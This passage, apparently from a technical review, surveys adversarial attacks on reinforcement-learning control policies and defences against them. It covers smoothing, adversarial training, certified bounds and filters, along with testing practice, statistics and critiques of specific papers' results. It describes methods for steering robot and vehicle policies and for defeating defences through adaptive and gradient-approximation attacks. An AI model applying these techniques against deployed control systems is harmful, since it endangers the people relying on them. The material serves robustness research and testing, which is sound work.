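| Close window | 4,505 | 4,378 | 4,261 | 575 | 485 | 482 | 4,367 | 4,412 |
| Open window | 566 | 586 | 501 | 295 | 272 | 254 | 4,092 | 4,383 |
| Close drawer | 4,760 | 4,858 | 4,588 | 4,867 | 4 | 4,860 | 2,156 | 4,237 |
| Open drawer | 1,607 | 1,158 | 736 | 579 | 403 | 378 | 4,161 | 4,802 |
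| Close tap | 3,409 | 4,108 | 2,235 | 2,829 | 1,559 | 1,789 | 4,304 | 4,740 |
| Open tap | 3,031 | 4,383 | 4,254 | 3,012 | 1,763 | 1,942 | 4,380 | 4,630 |
| Press handle | 4,726 | 4,302 | 2,375 | 3,042 | 1,888 | 4,067 | 3,226 | 4,321 |
| Pull handle | 4,268 | 534 | 1,086 | 33 | 10 | 30 | 4,094 | 4,468 |
| Lock door | 2,043 | 1,020 | 712 | 562 | 482 | 487 | 2,299 | 2,769 |
| Unlock door | 3,421 | 3,277 | 2,743 | 1,073 | 787 | 712 | 2,017 | 3,680 |

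ATLA barely reduced the attacker's reward for closing the window and increased it on both tap tasks. RAD's results were mixed, and they come from a reimplementation because its code is not public. SA-PPO reduced the attacker's reward on all ten tasks.

TDRT gave similar protection on eight tasks but failed on two. The attacker earned a reward of 4,860 for closing the drawer, almost as much as the 4,868 of a policy trained for that task, and 4,067 for pressing the handle. The paper's summary table omits the second failure, listing 1,928 as the best attack on that victim although the full results include a stronger one. It also understates the best attack on ATLA for the window task, giving 4,270 instead of 4,378.

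TDRT's clean return was 28.2 per cent higher than SA-PPO's on average, but a few large gains account for much of this. The median gain was about 13 per cent, and the largest, 96.5 per cent, came from the drawer-opening task, where TDRT gave no protection against an attack meant to make the arm close the drawer. SA-PPO resisted that attack, but its clean return was 2,156, less than half the undefended policy's 4,714.

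The strongest evidence for TDRT comes from a task in which a robot arm must lock a door while an attacker tries to make it unlock the door. Without an attack, TDRT's return was 3,680, compared with 2,017 for SA-PPO. The attacker's return was also slightly lower against TDRT than against SA-PPO.

TDRT penalises the policy less overall than SA-PPO does, so SA-PPO might have done as well with a smaller penalty. Yamabe and colleagues tried five penalty weights on four tasks. When the attacker wanted the drawer open, a weight of 0.2 gave TDRT a clean return of 4,843 and the attacker a return of 394. With the same weight, SA-PPO's clean return was 4,766 and the attacker's return was 670. When the attacker wanted the drawer closed, TDRT did not work at any weight. SA-PPO's protection appeared suddenly between weights of 0.1 and 0.2, where its clean return also fell from 4,129 to 2,183. A tester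 should therefore try several weights for each task.

Smoothing also helped against attackers with other aims. On HalfCheetah, the strongest attack meant to speed up a deliberately slow robot raised its return to 4,023 without a defence and to 2,606 with TDRT. In a separate test with a fully trained robot, attacks meant to lower the return reduced it to 160 without a defence, 2,826 with SA-PPO and 2,981 with TDRT.

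Smoothing also takes less time than training an attacker. On one window task, ordinary PPO took 2.2 hours to train, SA-PPO 3.8, TDRT 4.5 and ATLA 7.8, all on the same type of processor.

### Results against attacks on safety

Fan and colleagues tested hardened policies against their attack on safety, which uses recordings of safe behaviour. Liu and colleagues had trained these policies on three tasks, using either adversarial training or smoothing. The table shows the average safety cost per episode at a budget of 0.10.

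| Training | Car in circles | Drone in circles | Drone run |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 96.8 | 43.2 | 65.6 |
| Against reward-maximising attacks | 66.6 | 29.1 | 210.3 |
| Against cost-maximising attacks | 65.1 | 43.2 | 108.2 |
| With random noise | 71.9 | 46.7 | 259.2 |
| Smoothing, basic version | 56.1 | 15.3 | 28.6 |
| Smoothing, "klmc" version | 0.8 | 9.9 | 0.0 |
| Smoothing, "klmr" version | 31.3 | 13.8 | Excluded |

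Adversarial training helped the car somewhat but made the drone less safe than it was with no defence. This happened even to the policy trained against cost-maximising attacks, which had the same aim as the new attack. A policy can therefore learn to resist the perturbations used in training and still fail against different ones with the same aim. Each result comes from a single trained policy, so chance differences between training runs may explain part of the drone's increased danger.

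Adversarial training cut the car's safety cost under random noise from 48 to between 0.1 and 15, but the cost under the new attack was still at least 65. A test with random noise alone would therefore have made the training look more effective than it was.

All three kinds of smoothing lowered the safety cost but also made the policies worse at their tasks. On the drone run, smoothing reduced the clean return from 1,137 to 553. Fan and colleagues excluded the "klmr" policy from that task because its clean return was close to zero.

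Driving more cautiously may work as well as smoothing. In a task where a car must stay below a speed limit, some victims had trained with another safe training algorithm, FOCOPS, and learned to drive more slowly. They earned returns of 721 to 794, compared with 853 for the usual victim, but had no safety violations at budgets up to 0.10, even when the attacker could use their gradients. At 0.20, their safety cost was between 29 and 68, compared with 257 for the usual victim. Their margin below the speed limit protects the car only until the attacker can push it past that limit.

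Training the policy to withstand altered observations is more reliable than corrupting the recordings that the attacker learns from. In the task where a car drives in circles, corrupted recordings even made the attacker's model of unsafe states more accurate.

### Certifying that an action will not change

A policy that survives every attack in a test may still fail against one that nobody tried. Certified defences prove a limit on the effect of any attack within a given budget.

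CARRL, from 2020, computes the lowest value each action could have, given that the true state may differ slightly from the observed one. It then takes the action with the highest guaranteed value. If one action's value lies between 6 and 10 and another's between 7 and 8, CARRL chooses the second.

Randomised smoothing adds random noise to the observation many times and takes the action that the policy chooses most often. If the noise is Gaussian with standard deviation σ and the policy chooses that action with probability p, no perturbation shorter than

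σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

can change the choice. Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal cumulative distribution function, and the length is Euclidean. With σ = 0.1 and p = 0.9, the certified length is 0.128.

The certified length is often much smaller than the change a realistic attack makes. Ahmed's most robust policy had an average certified length of 0.141, and each observation contains 75 numbers. If the attacker changes all 75 equally, the certificate covers changes of only 0.016 per number, while Ahmed's attacks used budgets of 0.20 and more.

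The certificate also applies only if the agent adds the noise when it acts, which reduced clean success to about 65 per cent. It guarantees that an action won't change, but not that the action is a good one. Another policy in the same study had a longer certified length, 0.207, but a clean success rate of only 57.5 per cent even without the noise.

### Certifying the return

Other methods certify a minimum return for the whole episode. CROP did this in 2022, and ReCePS in 2024 turned the problem into a convex program. Li, Panda and Xiang (2026), in *Certifying Lower Bounds for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning under Adversarial State Perturbations*, extended ReCePS to agents that should avoid rare disasters. They certify the exponential utility

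(1/β) · ln E[ exp(β · return) ], with β below zero

instead of the average return. Suppose one policy earns 10 with probability 0.9 and nothing otherwise, while another always earns 8. The first has the higher average, 9, but at β = −0.5 its utility is only 4.5, compared with 8 for the safe policy.

The agent again acts on noisy observations, so a small perturbation only slightly changes the probability of each observation. If the attacker's changes add up to at most ε, no event's probability can change by more than

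2Φ( ε/(2σ) ) − 1

For σ = 0.05, the noise level in their spacecraft-landing test, this is 0.38 at ε = 0.05 and 0.95 at ε = 0.2. If returns lie between 0 and 1, an average of 0.9 therefore guarantees at least 0.52 at ε = 0.05, but gives no guarantee above 0 at ε = 0.2.

This budget covers the whole episode, whereas the budgets in most attack papers apply to each observation separately. Changing each of CartPole's four readings by 0.01 for 500 steps gives a perturbation of Euclidean length 0.45, which is nine times the noise level and too large for a useful guarantee.

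The bound also relies on the assumption that the attacker perturbs only the first observation. Earlier work proved that, for the average return, an attacker loses nothing by using the whole budget there. Li and colleagues assume that this is also true for risk-sensitive agents, and their guarantee depends on it. The printed sampling procedure wrongly applies the exponential after every step. It should add up the rewards first and then apply the exponential once.

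In their experiments, training an agent to avoid risk usually raises its certified minimum, especially at larger budgets, but too much risk aversion lowers it again. The best level of risk aversion for training can differ from the level used to evaluate the agent.

### Training on whole sets of observations

*Training Verifiably Robust Agents Using Set-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Wendl, Koller and colleagues, 2024) avoids the noise by passing all the allowed observations through the network at once, as a geometric shape called a zonotope. The resulting set contains every action the attacker could induce. It may also contain actions the attacker could not induce, because computing the exact set is NP-hard.

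Training then tries to shrink this set. For the network that estimates values, the loss is

½(c − y)² + (η/ε) · ln(diameter)

where c is the centre of the output set, y is the usual training target and η sets the importance of robustness. The policy network has a similar penalty on the size of its set of actions.

Suppose a policy computes the force 2x₁ − x₂, and the attacker can change each reading by 0.1. The force can then vary by 0.3 in either direction, so the diameter is 0.6. Halving both weights halves the diameter and lowers the penalty by 0.69η/ε, but it makes the policy respond less strongly to real changes.

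Smaller sets make the policy easier to verify. A verification program follows the set of possible states forward in time and checks, for example, that none of them touches an obstacle. If the set grows too quickly, the program cannot prove that the policy is safe, even when it is. Wendl and colleagues could verify their policies for perturbations up to nine times as large as they could for policies with standard training. Such a proof can directly rule out unsafe behaviour whatever the attacker's aim, unlike a bound on the return, but it depends on an accurate model of how the environment responds to the agent's actions.

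## Testing a hardened policy

Few hardened policies come with a proof of robustness, so most claims that a policy is robust rest on failed attacks. An attack can fail because the policy is robust or because the attack is weak, and the tester has to find out which. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) gives detailed advice on this for image classifiers, and most of it also applies to policies.

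### The order of work

These steps run roughly from cheap to expensive, so a tester can stop as soon as the policy fails one.

1. Fix the threat model: when the attacker acts, through which channel, and with what access, aim and budget. Without one, no experiment could disprove the claim. Assume that the attacker knows how the defence works.
2. Measure the clean return and compare it with an undefended policy's. This rules out a policy that resists attacks only because it does very little.
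3. Add random noise of the same size as the attack budget. This rules out fragility to ordinary sensor errors and gives a baseline for the attacks.
4. Run gradient attacks through the whole system, including any filter in front of the policy. This rules out weaknesses that such a search can find one observation at a time.
5. Train a new attacker on the hardened policy by reinforcement learning. This rules out weaknesses that the attacker can exploit only by planning ahead.
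6. Run a behaviour-targeted attack for each behaviour that would be dangerous. This rules out steering towards those behaviours, but not others.
7. Change the dynamics. This rules out a policy that has become too insensitive to react to real changes.

A pass at any step covers only the attacks the tester tried. Passing a test with random noise is especially weak evidence, because an attacker searches deliberately for rare failures that random trials are likely to miss. Carlini and colleagues point out that a system that fails once in a billion random trials has only a 0.1 per cent chance of failing during a million of them.

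The full results of Yamabe and colleagues show why the fifth step matters. They attacked a robot arm trained to open a window and hardened with PA-ATLA, an adversarial training method. The attacker's goal was to keep the window closed, and its reward was 482 with random noise, 483 with step-by-step PGD and 4,041 with SA-RL, a learned attacker. A tester who stopped at gradient attacks would have called this policy robust. Nakanishi and colleagues likewise note that early smoothing methods were not robust enough against stronger attacks.

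The test must also use a new attacker, because a retrained policy may beat only the adversary it was retrained against. This happened with the humanoid runner in Gleave and colleagues' experiments.

A learned attack can fail in training, however. Against the SA-PPO version of the same arm, the Behaviour Imitation Attack scored 21, while random noise scored 478. Yamabe and colleagues suspect that imitation training can collapse when a victim is hard to steer, whereas an attacker trained with a reward still gets useful guidance. A tester should therefore run both kinds of attack, after checking that each works on an undefended policy.

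### Which quantity to report

| Attacker's aim | What to report | What a single average can hide |
|---|---|---|
| Lower the return | Mean return and worst-percentile return | Rare disasters |
| Impose a behaviour | Attacker's reward and how often the victim completes the attacker's task | Reward for partial progress |
| Cause safety violations | Safety cost per episode and per step, and the share of episodes that end early | Crashes that cut the cost short |
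| Any of these, at several budgets | The result at each budget and the area under the curve | Collapse at the largest budget |

Suppose a policy earns 100 in 95 per cent of episodes and nothing in the rest. Its mean return is 95, but its mean over the worst 5 per cent of episodes is zero. In a test of 50 episodes, the worst 5 per cent is only two or three episodes, so measuring their mean return well takes a much longer test.

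Safety cost needs similar care because the total is the cost per step multiplied by the number of steps. If one attack causes violations on 10 per cent of 300 steps, the total cost is 30. If another causes violations on 25 per cent of steps but crashes the vehicle at step 80, the total is only 20. In their test on a wheeled robot, Fan and colleagues avoided this problem by counting every step remaining after the robot left the track as a violation. Counted that way, the totals for the two attacks above would be 30 and 240.

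The area under the curve summarises results over several budgets. For example, if the return is 200, 190, 170, 120 and 40 at budgets of 0, 0.005, 0.01, 0.025 and 0.05, joining the points with straight lines gives an area of 6.05. A policy that kept its clean return throughout would have an area of 10, so the normalised score is 0.605. This score looks moderate even though the policy has lost 80 per cent of its return at the largest budget.

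Testers who run several attacks should also record the worst result for each starting state. If one attack succeeds from half the starting states and another from the other half, each has a success rate of 50 per cent. An attacker who can see the starting state and choose the attack that works from it succeeds every time.

### When a difference is too small to matter

On the drawer-opening task, the black-box version of the Behaviour Imitation Attack earned 1,556 ± 607 over 50 episodes, and the no-box version earned 1,445 ± 610. The figures after the ± signs are standard deviations between episodes. Dividing each by √50 gives a standard error of about 86 for each average, so the standard error of the difference is

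√(86² + 86²) ≈ 122

The difference of 111 is less than one standard error, and its 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about −130 to 350, so the experiment does not show which attack is stronger. With this much variation, a tester would need about 470 episodes per attack for an 80 per cent chance of detecting a true difference of 111.

Neither attack opened the drawer in any of its 50 episodes, but this is still compatible with a true success rate of up to about 6 per cent.

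Running more episodes on one trained victim does not measure variation between training runs. Suppose a tester trains five victims in the same way, and an attacker earns 400, 420, 450, 480 and 3,900 against them. A thousand episodes with the first victim would give a precise average near 400 but would not reveal the 3,900 against the fifth. To judge a training method, the tester has to train several victims and treat each one's average as a single data point.

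Choosing the most successful of many attacks favours lucky results, so the tester should repeat that attack on new episodes before reporting its score.

### RoAd-RL and run-time filters

Some defences leave the trained policy unchanged and filter its observations while it runs. *RoAd-RL* (Mohan, Kriegl and Schön, 2026) presents an open-source library for testing such filters and a benchmark of 192 configurations. The benchmark combines six agents (DQN, PPO and SAC, each trained on LunarLander, a spacecraft landing task, and Highway, a driving task) with four attack conditions (none, FGSM, PGD and JSMA) and eight defence conditions (none and seven filters). Each configuration ran for 600 episodes, spread over five budgets from 0 to 0.05.

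The table shows the normalised area under the curve for PGD, where a score of 1 matches the clean policy. Smoothing averages the last three observations, and the median filter takes the middle value of the last five. Squeezing rounds each reading to one of 16 levels. Clipping limits readings that are far from the recent median, and the detector replaces suspicious observations with the last one it accepted.

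| Agent | No filter | Smoothing | Median | Random noise | Squeezing | Clipping | Detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LunarLander, DQN | 0.85 | 0.87 | 0.85 | 0.80 | 0.43 | −0.47 | −2.02 |
| LunarLander, PPO | 1.43 | 1.32 | 1.43 | 1.88 | 1.68 | −16.4 | −11.7 |
| LunarLander, SAC | 0.59 | 0.75 | 0.66 | 0.56 | 0.35 | −0.85 | −0.63 |
| Highway, DQN | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.91 | 0.99 | 0.98 |
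| Highway, PPO | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Highway, SAC | 1.00 | 0.53 | 0.55 | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.30 | 0.17 |

Several filters did more harm than the attacks. The attacks had almost no effect on the Highway SAC agent, but the detector reduced its return by more than four-fifths. Squeezing is harmful because rounding a reading between −1 and 1 to 16 levels can change it by 0.067, which is more than the largest attack budget. Clipping may fail because a landing craft's readings can change suddenly even without an attack. Its leg-contact sensors read zero until touchdown, so a filter that compares them with recent values could remove the signal that it has landed.

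When Mohan and colleagues tested temporal smoothing on six agents under three attacks, it raised the score in 6 of 18 cases, lowered it in 9 and made no difference in 3. These results are too mixed to support their conclusion that smoothing performs consistently well. The one large gain was for the LunarLander SAC agent under PGD, from 0.59 to 0.75. Smoothing nearly halved the Highway SAC agent's score, perhaps because an average of three observations is out of date in fast traffic.

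Even the gains may disappear against an attacker who knows about the filter. All three attacks use the policy's gradients, but the library's attack function receives the observation and the policy without the filter, so it optimises perturbations for a policy that acts on unfiltered observations. If an attacker shifts a reading by +0.05, −0.05 and +0.05 on three successive steps, smoothing reduces the shift to 0.017. If the attacker shifts it by +0.05 each time, the average also shifts by 0.05, so smoothing doesn't help. A better test would include attackers that link their perturbations over time as well as attackers that don't. *TCRL* (2026), which presents a robust training method for agents with safety limits, reports results against both.

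Other results in the benchmark also need checking:

- The Highway PPO agent scored exactly 1.000 under every attack and filter. A policy that always chooses the same action would produce this result, so a tester should check whether the agent responds to its observations at all.
- The LunarLander PPO agent was poorly trained, and dividing by a small clean return exaggerates every change. If the clean return were 20, a score of −16.4 would mean an average of −328.
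- The budgets for SAC limit the Euclidean length of the perturbation, while those for DQN and PPO limit each reading separately. With 25 readings, a budget of 0.05 lets an attacker change all of them by 0.05 for DQN but only by 0.01 for SAC.

The benchmark includes neither a random-noise attack nor a learned attacker, and it tests one trained agent per algorithm and task. It is more useful as evidence that filters can do damage than as a ranking of defences.

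### Hidden gradients

Filters can also make a gradient attack fail without removing the weakness. Rounding, for example, usually gives the same value after a tiny change in the input, so the gradient is zero. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined nine defences for image classifiers from one conference. Seven relied on hidden gradients, and new attacks defeated six of those completely and the seventh partially.

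An attacker can run the real filter when computing the policy's output but replace it with a smooth approximation when computing the gradient. If the filter changes its input only slightly, the approximation can be the input itself. If the filter is random, the attacker averages the gradient over many draws.

Athalye and colleagues list five signs of hidden gradients:

- One-step attacks do better than attacks with many steps.
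- Black-box attacks do better than white-box ones.
- An unlimited budget does not bring complete success.
- Random search finds adversarial examples that gradient attacks miss.
- A larger budget does not increase success.

The DQN agent on LunarLander shows the first sign, since FGSM reduced its score to 0.79 and PGD only to 0.85. PGD's ten steps, each a tenth of the budget, may have left part of the budget unused, or its perturbations may have caused larger errors that did less harm over the episode. The tester can distinguish these explanations by comparing the loss each attack reaches on the same observations, since a lower loss for PGD means that its search was inadequate.

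A defence that shows none of the five signs can still fail. *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* (2022) describes one that fails once the attacker averages gradients over its randomness. The alternative to a checklist is to design an attack for each defence. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020) demonstrates this on thirteen defences, using each one's paper and source code to find reasons it might fail.

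### Gimitest and changed conditions

RoAd-RL changes only what the agent observes. *Gimitest* (Gross, Mazouni and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool that can also change the environment. It wraps the simulator's functions for starting an episode and taking a step, so a tester can alter the state, physics or observations at any point and log what happens.

Gross and colleagues demonstrated three kinds of test on single agents. In LunarLander, they searched for initial forces that made a well-trained policy crash or fly out of view. Random search showed that pushes downwards and to the right were especially dangerous, while two guided searches found separate clusters of failures. Using only one of these methods would have missed part of this pattern.

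The second test used FGSM on a car that has to climb a hill. It mapped the states in which the attack changed the car's action. Most of these states were near the start or came while the car was building momentum. The test did not measure the resulting loss of return.

The third test, in CartPole, found more than 100 cases where the policy succeeded from a difficult starting position but failed from an easier one, with the pole closer to upright. Such a test is useful when nobody knows the best possible score, because a policy that can handle the harder case should also handle the easier one.

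Gimitest also supports tests with several agents. Gross and colleagues used GPT-4 to write CartPole tests that change gravity, mass and pole length. The tool does not yet run tests in parallel, and they have not studied it with external simulators such as CARLA, which simulates driving. Gimitest makes tests easier to run, but the tester still has to supply strong attacks.

### Common errors and their signs

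| Error | Sign | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Weak attack | It does no more harm than noise, or fails against an undefended policy | Double the number of steps, add random starting points, and retrain learned attackers |
| Hidden gradients | Any of the five signs above | Attack through the filter, and add attacks that need no gradients |
| Budget set on unscaled observations | The same ε is negligible for one reading and huge for another | State the budget for each reading in physical units |
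| Tuning on the test attack | The policy resists that attack but fails against others | Keep some attacks and starting states for the final test |

An attack budget of 0.05 is negligible for a speed in metres per second, but for an angle in radians it is almost 3 degrees. Standardising the observations helps but can introduce another error. Yamabe and colleagues calculate the scaling separately for each victim during training. If the height of an undefended arm has a standard deviation of 10 centimetres and that of a hardened arm only 5, a budget of 0.3 standard deviations lets the attacker shift the undefended arm's height reading by 3 centimetres but the hardened arm's by only 1.5. The hardened arm would then look more robust partly because it faced a weaker attack. Setting the same limits in physical units for both arms avoids this.

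Tuning a defence on the test attack is harder to spot in a published result. Carlini and colleagues warn that a defence can overfit to the attack used in training, even if that attack was the strongest available beforehand. The same can happen when a developer uses an attack to choose a penalty weight or a checkpoint. The final test should therefore include an attack that was not used for those choices, ideally run by someone who did not build the defence.
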